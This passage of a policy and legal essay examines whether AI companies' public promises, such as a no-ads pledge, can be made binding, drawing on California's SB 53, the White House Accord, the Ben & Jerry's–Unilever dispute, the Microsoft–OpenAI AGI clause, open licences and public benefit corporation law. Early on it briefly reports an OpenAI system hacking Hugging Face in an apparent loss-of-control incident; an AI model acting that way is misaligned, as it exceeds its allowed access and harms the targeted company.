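The first public accusation came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The attorney general's office would not say whether it was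 investigating (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI was reinterpreting its framework in the way Schelling described, but under SB 53 a court could decide whether the new reading was right.

The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every sixteen minutes in the first half of 2026. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, and amendments also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. This narrowing mattered within a year, when an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident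 only if it causes death or bodily injury.

Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties. Duball reports that lawyers who brought a class action over the Hugging Face hack relied on California's computer-fraud law. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for handling safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, which helps when outsiders could not see that a promise was broken.

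New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California is still settling how detailed the frameworks must be and which companies the law should cover (Ziosi, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). The state has also passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires a lab to hire one (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Moses also reports that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In December, California's attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill with "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

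All of these measures concern safety. A developer could put its advertising policy in the same document as its safety framework, but SB 53 would still penalise only failures that concern catastrophic risk. A similar law could work for business models. A legislature could require a company that advertises a lasting promise to keep that promise until the company has published a change and the reasons for it. The legislature could also set a notice period, which SB 53 omits.

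### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an agreement with President Trump known as the White House Accord. They committed to internal controls on their models, staff with the authority to oversee them, independent audits and review by a board committee. The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball.

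In December the White House published deadlines for AI companies' safety commitments. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

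The dates make the promises easier to check, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or does not. Consumer law might also apply if a company falsely claimed to have one, because the claim would be about the present. The FTC would still have to show that the claim mattered to consumers. Duball notes that Trump left out the FTC when he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

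### Could any of this keep ads out of Claude?

Suppose Anthropic announced that free users of Claude would see labelled ads in thirty days, and explained why. The pledge allows for a change with an explanation, so people who had read it would have trouble arguing that it misled them. Viewers of the Super Bowl commercials have a better argument, because the line "But not to Claude" had no such qualification, and the FTC looks at the overall impression an ad makes. The FTC would still need evidence that the commercials were misleading when they ran, for instance that Anthropic was already planning ads. Unfairness would also be hard to prove, because free users could leave.

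The legal position changes with the way the company goes about it:

| What the company does | Who could act in the United States | What they might obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Shows labelled ads to free users after clear notice | Probably nobody | Nothing |
| Puts ads into a yearly plan it sold as ad-free, before the year ends | Subscribers, state attorneys general, the FTC | Partial refunds, or a delay until renewal |
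| Uses old conversations to target the ads, after promising not to and without asking | The FTC, state attorneys general | An order requiring consent for the old data |
| Lets advertisers influence answers in secret | The FTC, state attorneys general | An order, and state penalties |
| Tells investors it will stay ad-free while preparing to sell ads | People who bought the shares | Damages, if the price falls |

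The law is strongest against advertisers' secret influence on answers. A company that lets advertisers shape answers while denying it deceives people every day, and disguising an ad can be deceptive even if the company made no promise. This makes OpenAI's pledge of independent answers more enforceable than Anthropic's pledge of no ads, if someone can prove the influence. Anthropic could make its pledge more enforceable by moving it from the blog into Claude's terms of service and promising users a year's notice before any ads appear.

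## Can a contract with an outside party make a promise last?

Moving the no-ads pledge into Claude's terms of service would make every user a party to it, but Anthropic writes those terms and can change them after giving notice. A contract with a single strong outsider is harder to change because the outsider has to agree. The parties to a contract can enforce it, but they can also agree to amend or cancel it. Other people usually have no say, even if the contract would have helped them. A promise to the public therefore needs a counterparty who will still want it kept when the company offers something in exchange for release.

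### What Unilever signed in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made political campaigning part of the business. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, and buyers were interested. Unilever, the consumer-goods group, bought it in 2000 after agreeing to protect its social mission. Unilever's lawyers had to devise a form of governance that would make its bid stand out, according to the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief that the company's charity, Ben & Jerry's Foundation, and the company's former independent directors filed jointly. The brief quotes Ronald Soiefer, Unilever's chief counsel at the time, on the resulting arrangement: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

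The merger agreement and a shareholders' agreement divided control of the company. Unilever kept finance, operations and anything the contracts didn't assign to someone else, and it chose the chief executive. An eleven-seat board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could block the chief executive's decisions on new products, product standards, marketing material and uses of the trademark. Unilever controlled two seats. Independent directors held the other nine and chose their own successors. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing.

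Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School know of no earlier company that let self-appointed guardians of a mission override its investors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, give the fullest account of how the arrangement worked and broke down. (Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.)

The contracts left two problems unresolved. First, they listed eleven priorities for the mission, mostly about sustainability, charity and farming, but the company's articles described a "progressive, nonpartisan" mission to end injustice at home and abroad, which could cover almost anything. Second, the merger agreement treated any breach as irreparable damage and entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order to stop it, but once the sale closed, Ben & Jerry's was a Unilever subsidiary under a chief executive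 Unilever had picked.

### Two quiet decades and a public break

The two sides settled their disputes in private for about twenty years. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing the factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy and betray the mission, and by their account Unilever backed down. The directors also resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. They sometimes considered suing but did not.

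In July 2020 the Ben & Jerry's board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream in Israel and the territories under licence since the late 1980s. Israeli law forbids a seller to discriminate between customers by location, so he could not legally stop selling only to the settlements. In July 2021 the company announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board told NBC that the announcement did not reflect its position.

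At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. Unilever settled with him in June 2022 by giving him the rights he needed to run the business permanently in Israel and the territories, under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. The board had not consented and sued within days. That August a federal judge refused to block the transfer because Ben & Jerry's had not shown irreparable harm. The clause calling every breach irreparable did not help, because judges decide that question for themselves.

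The directors and Unilever settled in December 2022, and the settlement did not change Zinger's rights. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to give $5 million over two years to human-rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. In a 2023 amendment it also agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or on the farmers who grow them. But Unilever could refuse Mittal's choices on reasonable grounds. It refused the first two groups she named, and an arbitrator ruled in March 2024 that the refusal was reasonable.

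### How the owner got past the board

The board sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking four statements about Gaza and withholding the promised payments. It later alleged that Unilever had also stopped a post critical of Donald Trump. Unilever denied censoring the company.

Unilever could use the powers it had kept to put pressure on the mission. It funded the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received more than $68 million over 24 years, and in 2025 it demanded an audit and then cut off the money. It also moved to replace the chief executive, Dave Stever. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation brief, a Unilever executive had warned him, "You need to fix your board", and the directors got four days to respond to his removal. Unilever maintains that Stever resigned voluntarily.

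In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum could not dismiss the independent directors, so within days of the split it amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, counting years already served, and to require them to sign Magnum's code of conduct. The limit disqualified Mittal and two colleagues, and the remaining independent directors resigned instead of signing, which left only the two board members whom the owner had appointed.

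The former directors argue that disqualifying someone to get rid of them amounts to removal, which the merger agreement forbids without a majority's written request. They cite an 1879 New York decision that a company cannot use its bylaws to take away a right it has already granted by contract. VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum* reported Magnum's reply that its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement".

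On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that the merger agreement does not let the directors or the Foundation sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors (Reuters, in Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, and they can sue in their own names over the missed payments. Castel conceded that the board's authority was "in tension" with the limits on its power to sue (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026). He also let Magnum replace Unilever as the main defendant, so Unilever, which made the promise in 2000, has mostly left the case.

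Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the Foundation. *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that Cohen thinks the company appointed them improperly, while a spokesperson says the appointments follow the merger agreement. In September Magnum accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing both companies for defamation.

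### Did the board defeat its own mission?

Fried and Reiter argue that the directors hurt Unilever's investors and also brought about the opposite of what they wanted, since Zinger now has permanent rights where he used to have a licence that could expire. They predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove, and they think the risk of a similar outcome may explain why Anthropic gave its stockholders a way to remove its guardians.

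The evidence on investors is weaker than the evidence on the mission. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value soon after the 2021 announcement, but it published disappointing results in the same week, and rising commodity prices were reducing its margins. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but that period included Unilever's failed bid for the consumer-health business of the drug company GSK, which investors disliked. Neither figure isolates the cost of the boycott, though the lawsuits and the pension funds' sales certainly caused trouble for Unilever.

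Fried and Reiter also doubt that the board was pursuing the mission. They read the historical mission as confined to matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and farming, and point out that the contracts of 2000 included a commitment to help Unilever sell ice cream in Israel. The wording supports this reading, but it also supports the broader one held by the former directors, who answer that Ben & Jerry's campaigned on the Gulf War and Cold War military spending before Unilever bought it.

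The mission clearly suffered, because the ice cream is still on sale in the settlements and the old board is gone. But the former directors blame Unilever, which they say broke the contract by transferring the business without their consent. By their account the board had too little power, whereas Fried and Reiter think it had too much. The founders side with the directors. Greenfield resigned during the dispute, and Cohen says Magnum is in the "process of destroying" the brand's future, according to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum* (2026).

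Both explanations contain some truth. The directors announced a decision that they needed Unilever's managers to carry out, and Fried and Reiter suggest that they may have misjudged the limits of their power. Unilever put up with the board for two decades while its demands did the company little harm. When the board made a damaging demand, Unilever found that it could overrule the directors first and argue about the contract afterwards. By the time a judge ruled on the second lawsuit, the directors had lost their seats.

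### Microsoft and artificial general intelligence

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, invested $1 billion in 2019, and its contract gave it a licence to OpenAI's technology, except for AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the nonprofit's board was to decide when the company had built it. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the company's plans, points out in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the exclusion left OpenAI free not to commercialise AGI if that would serve humanity better.

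Microsoft was poorly suited to safeguard this promise because it stood to lose from it. The exclusion protected the public, which was not a party to the contract. Of the two parties, only OpenAI had a reason to keep the clause, and it increasingly needed things from Microsoft.

The companies weakened the clause in stages. The Information reported in December 2024 that they had agreed the year before to treat AGI as reached only when OpenAI had systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit. This changed the test from a technical one to a financial one. In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to reorganise so that it could issue ordinary shares. Under the agreement they announced on 28 October 2025, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run until 2032 and include models built after AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to confirm any claim to have reached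 AGI, and confirmation would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue.

When OpenAI announced an investment from Amazon in February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the procedure for declaring it had not changed. Two months later they amended the contract again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. Declaring AGI would therefore not end Microsoft's access to the models or stop the payments.

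Neither company broke its word at any stage. Microsoft gained certainty, and OpenAI gained its new structure and the freedom to sell through other cloud companies. In Schelling's example, a seller pays a third party to cancel the buyer's bet. OpenAI had made its commitment directly to the company that wanted it cancelled, so nobody had to pay a third party.

### Licences that nobody can take back

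A company can also use an open-source software licence to give everyone a permission at once, so that no later negotiation can undo it. The history of Redis, a program many websites use to store data they need quickly, shows how much these licences protect.

Salvatore Sanfilippo released Redis in 2009 under the BSD licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. In August 2018 the company behind Redis put tighter terms on some add-on modules, and he reassured users in a post called "Redis will remain BSD licensed". He stepped down as Redis's lead developer in 2020. In March 2024 the company moved all new versions to licences that restrict cloud providers from selling Redis as a service. It did not need permission from outside contributors, because the BSD licence also lets anyone reuse their code on other terms.

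The promise held for the old versions but not for the next one. Eight days after Redis's announcement, the Linux Foundation launched Valkey, a free continuation of the last BSD-licensed version, with backing from Amazon, Google and Oracle. In May 2025 Redis again offered an open-source licence as an option, though a stricter one than BSD.

Redis users were better placed than the directors of Ben & Jerry's, who had to persuade a court to stop Unilever while Unilever remained free to act. Anyone with a copy of the old Redis already has permission to keep using and modifying it, so the company would have to sue to stop them. Software is safer still when many people own the copyright. Thousands of people own parts of the Linux kernel under a licence that requires modified versions to stay free, so nobody could realistically collect the consents needed to make it proprietary.

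AI companies can do the same with a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model. In August 2025 OpenAI published two models under the Apache licence, which grants "perpetual" and "irrevocable" rights as long as users follow its terms. If OpenAI put ads into every plan, people running these models on their own machines would see none. But a published model goes out of date faster than a database does. Volunteers can maintain Redis for years, but keeping an old model competitive means training a new one, which few outsiders can afford.

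Meta was the best-known American advocate of open models. In a July 2024 letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that giving models away did not undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to them was not its business. Like Netflix's reason for refusing ads, this reason holds only while the business stays the same. Zuckerberg had also said in an April 2024 interview that Meta was not committed to releasing everything it built and would hold a model back if releasing it seemed irresponsible.

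In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source. The following April Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence lab, without publishing the weights, and said that it hoped to open future versions. That hope does not bind Meta, and developers who built products on Llama, its earlier family of open models, cannot demand an open successor. They also have weaker rights to the old models than the Apache licence would give them. Meta's Llama 3 licence is not expressly irrevocable, Meta can end it for anyone who breaches its terms, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask for permission.

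Publishing weights does not help a lab that has promised to hold a model back. A lab that publishes weights and then finds a dangerous flaw also cannot recall the copies.

### Reaching the next version

A contract covers future versions of Qt, a toolkit for building the windows and menus of computer programs. KDE, a volunteer project that makes a desktop for Linux, depended on Qt and feared that its owner, Trolltech, might stop releasing free versions. In 1998, KDE and Trolltech created the KDE Free Qt Foundation. If the owner goes more than twelve months without releasing a free version, the foundation may publish Qt under a BSD-style licence. Competitors could then use Qt without paying, and the owner would lose much of its income from selling licences.

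Qt has since passed to Nokia, then to the Finnish firm Digia and then to the Qt Company, and the free version has survived each change. In April 2020 KDE's representative reported that the Qt Company, under pressure for revenue in the pandemic, was considering reserving new releases for paying customers for twelve months, the longest the contract allowed. The company said this did not reflect its plans. The episode suggests that an owner short of cash will look for the limits of its promise, and that it helps to have defined those limits precisely.

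The foundation has a strong interest in the promise and can carry out the penalty itself. Its threat to release the code also resembles Williamson's hostage, because the owner would lose far more from the release than KDE would gain. The Ben & Jerry's directors had no comparable threat.

### A tighter contract for a lab

An AI company that wanted to bind itself to keep ads out of its assistant could sign a contract with a consumer organisation that it does not own, fund or appoint people to. The organisation would have to give something in return, such as certifying the product, because American courts rarely enforce a promise made for nothing. The contract should let the organisation sue in its own name and bind any buyer of the company. It should also forbid the company from using its bylaws, or any other document it controls, to change the organisation's legal position.

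The outside party may agree to release the company from its promise in exchange for money. The hypothetical company described earlier would gain $10 billion by dropping its promise. If the consumer organisation valued the promise at $1 billion, any payment between those sums would leave both of them better off, but the public would then see ads. The company could guard against this by giving several organisations separate rights to enforce the promise, so that it would have to buy out all of them, or by choosing an organisation whose charter forbids it to accept money for a release.

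A contract can fix damages in advance, which spares the enforcer from proving what a breach cost. But American courts generally enforce such a sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, not a penalty. A consumer group that loses almost nothing when ads appear could not defend a claim for $10 billion. Subscribers could more easily defend a claim for a refund. If the company had 20 million subscribers paying $240 a year and owed each of them a year's fee on introducing ads, it would owe $4.8 billion. In the earlier example, the company would then keep its promise if it expected to lose at least about 23.5% of its existing profit, instead of about 27%. A refund of that size would add to the fear of losing customers but not replace it.

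*Term.* Soiefer spoke of perpetuity, but many American courts let either side end a contract with no stated term after reasonable notice. If the term is fixed, the company can prepare its ads for the day after it expires. A rolling term avoids this. For example, the contract could always have five years left to run, so a company that wanted to leave would have to give five years' notice. At a discount rate of 10%, the delay would cut the $10 billion gain to about $6.2 billion in today's money. That would not deter a patient company, but one that needed cash this year would get none from leaving, and its users would have five years to find another assistant.

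To catch hidden commissions and slanted answers, the contract would need an inspector with access to the company's payments and its models' instructions. The Ben & Jerry's directors complain that Unilever restricted managers' communications with them and never gave them the report of the Foundation's audit. Google's Fitbit commitments avoid this problem by giving a trustee the right to inspect Google's records. OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general let them hire experts at OpenAI's expense when the company proposes to narrow the nonprofit's rights.

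A company accepts terms like these only to get something it badly wants, as Unilever did to buy Ben & Jerry's and Google did to buy Fitbit. The outsiders with the most leverage over an AI lab are its investors and cloud providers, and they would mostly be happy to see it earn more from ads. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which Anthropic must pay for computing, have no obvious reason to insist that Claude stay free of ads. Large business customers might insist, because they don't want advertisers near their employees' work. A bank that signs a five-year contract for Claude could probably get a no-ads clause, but it would cover only the bank's own accounts.

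## Does public benefit corporation status bind a company?

A company can write a public purpose into its own charter without an outsider's agreement, which a contract would require. Both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company have done this by becoming public benefit corporations (PBCs) in Delaware, the state where most large American companies incorporate. The status matters most when keeping a promise costs money, because directors of an ordinary Delaware company who admit to giving up profit for the public's sake can lose in court, as the owners of Craigslist did in 2010.

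### Craigslist and the ordinary rule

Craigslist, the classified-ads website, charges for a few kinds of listings and offers the rest for free. In 2004 eBay bought 28.4% of the company. The founder, Craig Newmark, and the chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, owned the rest. After eBay launched a competing site in the United States, the two men used their control of the board to pass three measures in January 2008, and told eBay afterwards.

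They staggered the board's elections so that only one of the three seats came up each year. They also offered new shares to any owner who gave Craigslist first refusal on their stock. Newmark and Buckmaster accepted but eBay did not, so its stake fell to 24.9%, just under the 25% it needed to be sure of electing a director under the old voting system. They also adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", which would let stockholders buy new shares for a fraction of a cent if an outsider acquired 15% of the company. The pill effectively stopped eBay from selling its whole stake to one buyer.

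Newmark and Buckmaster defended the pill as a way to bind Craigslist after their deaths. They said eBay might buy shares from their heirs and abandon the site's "public-service mission in favor of increased monetization". eBay sued. Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* records that the judge, William Chandler, cancelled the pill and the share issue but let the staggered board stand. In his opinion, published by Delaware Courts, Chandler said he admired their wish to serve communities. But he held that because they had chosen a for-profit company and taken millions of dollars from eBay, they had to try to increase the company's value for its stockholders.

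The ruling is narrower than that line suggests. Chandler was applying the tougher test that Delaware judges use for takeover defences, and he did not order Craigslist to charge for more listings. He noted that in ordinary business decisions, judges accept any rational judgement that higher wages, charity or a particular culture will eventually benefit stockholders. Newmark and Buckmaster made no serious attempt to prove that their culture was profitable, and Chandler found that their real motive was to punish eBay. He added that nobody could have objected if they had been the only stockholders. In *eBay Domestic Holdings Inc. v. Newmark* (2010), the law firm Morris James concluded that people who want to run a company as a hobby should choose their investors carefully.

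Directors of an ordinary company can therefore refuse to sell ads if they believe that refusing will pay off in the long run, as Netflix's managers said they did in 2019. If they know it won't, they risk breaching their duty to stockholders. The hypothetical company described earlier would gain $10 billion by dropping its no-ads promise, so its directors could not honestly say that keeping it was good for stockholders.

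### Delaware's rules for PBCs

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a PBC as a for-profit company whose charter names at least one specific public benefit. Almost any good effect on people other than stockholders qualifies, including artistic, economic, religious or technological effects. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. That wording could support arguments for or against ads in Claude.

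The directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter. The law assigns no weights to the three. A director satisfies this duty by making a decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock does not by itself make a director interested, so a director whose shares would rise sharply in value if the company sold ads may still vote on whether to sell ads.

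Directors also owe no duty to the members of the public who are supposed to benefit. Unless the charter says otherwise, a director who has no conflict of interest but fails to balance the required interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. This protects directors' own money, because a Delaware company can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

At least once every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit, including the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual information and an assessment of its progress. The board chooses the objectives and standards, so it could pick ones that don't cover advertising. Delaware doesn't require an outside evaluation or a public report (Goodwin, *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status*,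 2020).

Only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty, and together they must hold at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million of shares is enough. For a company worth $1 trillion, 2% would be $20 billion, so listing would cut the required holding by a factor of 10,000. A thousand users with $2,000 of shares each could then sue together. But investors who think the directors care too little about profit can sue under the same rule, and they will usually have more money for lawyers.

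Delaware companies used to need a two-thirds vote of the outstanding shares to adopt or drop public benefit corporation status. Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) records the old rule for adopting it. In July 2020 the state lowered both requirements to a majority, according to Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). This made the status more attractive to companies that were unsure about it, but a weaker commitment for those that already had it. The board must still propose dropping the status before stockholders vote, so a majority of investors cannot end it against the directors' wishes, though they can elect different directors.

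### What the status does for a no-ads promise

Public benefit corporation status is barely a commitment in Elster's sense, because it removes hardly any of a company's later options. But it does let directors turn down profit for the public's sake more safely, and say so openly.

Suppose the hypothetical company is a PBC and its managers propose ads. The board could refuse, arguing that ads would give the company a stake in steering private conversations. It could also accept, arguing as OpenAI does that ad revenue would pay for free access. If the directors had studied the question and had no private deal with an advertiser, either decision would almost certainly survive a lawsuit. PBC status therefore protects the board whether it wants to keep the promise or drop it.

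A PBC can make its charter stricter than the law requires. It could name "an assistant that no advertiser pays to influence" as its public benefit and require a yearly public report with outside certification. It could also remove the directors' default protection. Any Delaware company, PBC or not, can also ban ads in its charter and require a vote of, for example, 80% to lift the ban. Delaware law then requires the same 80% vote to change the voting requirement. Investors would bargain hard over such a clause, which may be why companies prefer general purposes.

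### Is a permission worth having?

Supporters of public benefit corporation (PBC) status think companies often break promises because directors believe, or can claim to believe, that the law requires it. The law firm Cooley (2021) notes that a PBC's board could, at least in theory, put the wider community's interests ahead of shareholders'. Suz Mac Cormac, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster (2022), argues that what companies say about social responsibility is rarely legally binding, and called one listed company's switch to PBC status "monumental".

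Public benefit corporation (PBC) status probably matters most when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay 2026). He says Elon Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the company. A PBC's directors could have weighed the effect on users. But the status would not have protected WhatsApp's promise, because its owners wanted to sell.

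Critics reply that a permission is useless if nobody has a reason to use it. Anthropic made much the same point in 2023, when it explained why it was adding a trust to choose some of its directors. It wrote that PBC status makes it legal for directors to balance public interests against stockholder value but does not make them accountable to the public or "align their incentives" with the public's interests. Stockholders still elect directors and can sue them, and directors are often paid in shares. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, Delaware's attorney general also went beyond balancing and obtained a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security", Delaware News (2025) reports.

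Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". Public benefit is also harder to measure than profit, and Kreps doubts that people in Silicon Valley, who already believe their work is good for humanity, will ask the right questions about it.

Judges have settled little of this. The Craigslist ruling came before PBCs existed in Delaware, and no Delaware court appears to have held a PBC's directors liable for getting the balance wrong. In 2024 the court that decided Craigslist dismissed a claim that Meta's directors should have considered the harm Meta does to its stockholders' other investments, which confirmed that an ordinary company's directors serve investors in that company. The lack of cases against PBC directors probably means that few stockholders want to sue a company for earning too much, and that those who do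 are aware that the legal test favours the board. It might instead mean that the directors balance well.

### Companies that took the status, and one that gave it up

In February 2021, Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, became the first listed company to convert to a PBC. Veeva (2021) reported that 99% of voting shareholders were in favour. Its new charter requires directors to consider customers, employees, partners and communities. The vote suggests that investors expected the change to cost them little. Veeva's customers pay for its software, so serving them well usually makes it money.

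By August 2021 the listed PBCs also included the insurer Lemonade, the online-course company Coursera and the egg producer Vital Farms, according to Faegre Drinker (2021). Shareholders of fifteen other public companies voted that year on proposals to convert, and none of those companies had faced such a proposal the year before. Ortutay adds the eyewear company Warby Parker and notes that every listed PBC is much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Of the companies on Faegre Drinker's list, the biotechnology firm Zymergen sold itself in 2022 after its shares collapsed, and the indoor vegetable grower AppHarvest went bankrupt in 2023. These failures are little evidence of whether PBC status binds a company, because neither company had to choose in public between its stated benefit and a large profit.

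In 2017, Etsy, the marketplace for handmade goods, gave up its B Corp certification rather than become a benefit corporation. The nonprofit B Lab awards the certification to companies that meet its social standards, and it required Etsy to adopt benefit-corporation status to keep it. Etsy declined after activist investors had pressed for higher profits and the board had replaced the chief executive.

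Musk's AI company, xAI, dropped its benefit corporation status altogether. It had incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, as Peterson reported in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada's rules are stricter on paper than Delaware's. The state requires a yearly outside assessment and a published report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

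In August 2025 CNBC reported, citing Nevada state records, that xAI had ended its benefit corporation status by 9 May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its founding mission. Hardly anyone outside xAI seems to have noticed the change for more than a year. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a law-journal article published in spring 2025, still described xAI as a benefit corporation. Dropping the status was easy because Musk was the sole director and customers had no vote.

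SpaceX absorbed xAI's parent on 2 February 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing* (2026). The cover of SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) describes the combined business as "a Texas corporation". Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Musk, questioned by OpenAI's lawyer in his lawsuit, agreed that operating as a for-profit creates "some safety risk" and that xAI has that risk too.

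### A safety committee that companies could not abolish

Fan and Nguyen compare the structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI before OpenAI's reorganisation and xAI's merger into SpaceX. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled a for-profit business. Anthropic combined PBC status with a trust that would eventually choose most of its directors. xAI was also a PBC, but its only director was Musk, who ran several other companies. Musk had sent Nvidia chips reserved for Tesla to X and xAI, and Fan and Nguyen think that as sole director he may have felt free to act despite such conflicts of interest.

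They conclude that experiments with corporate form have not made AI companies put safety first. Their main evidence is that OpenAI's safety staff kept resigning, including both leaders of the team responsible for controlling future, more powerful systems. The resignations are reasonable evidence of conflict inside OpenAI, but they cannot show that a conventional company would have done better.

Fan and Nguyen propose changing state corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety, modeled on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. The committee would have three independent directors with expertise in AI safety, and its work would include safety audits. Fan and Nguyen accept that the committee would cost startups money they need for building models, but think the danger justifies the expense.

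The proposal addresses the weakness that xAI exposed, because a company could not abolish a committee that the law requires. But corporate law varies by state, so a company could avoid Delaware's rule by reincorporating in Texas or Nevada, unless the rule covered every developer that did business in the state, as California's SB 53 does. The comparison with audit committees is also limited, because an audit committee checks a company's accounts against detailed accounting standards, with help from outside auditors, while experts still disagree about how to test an AI system for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI already has a safety committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

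A safety committee would have no say over ads unless they endangered users. A similar committee for business-model promises would have an easier job in one respect, since checking whether a company has taken advertisers' money is closer to ordinary auditing than predicting what a model will do is. Its members could inspect the payments and report a breach to stockholders. But if those stockholders elected the members and stood to profit from the ads, they could choose directors who would not object.

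## Did nonprofit control hold OpenAI to its promises?

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that has no owners, appoints the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation, so investors who want more profit cannot elect a board that agrees with them. A nonprofit has controlled OpenAI since 2015. In that time OpenAI has promised to do research without regard to profit, to cap what its investors could earn, and to stop competing if a careful rival came close to building AGI first.

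### Donations and capped returns

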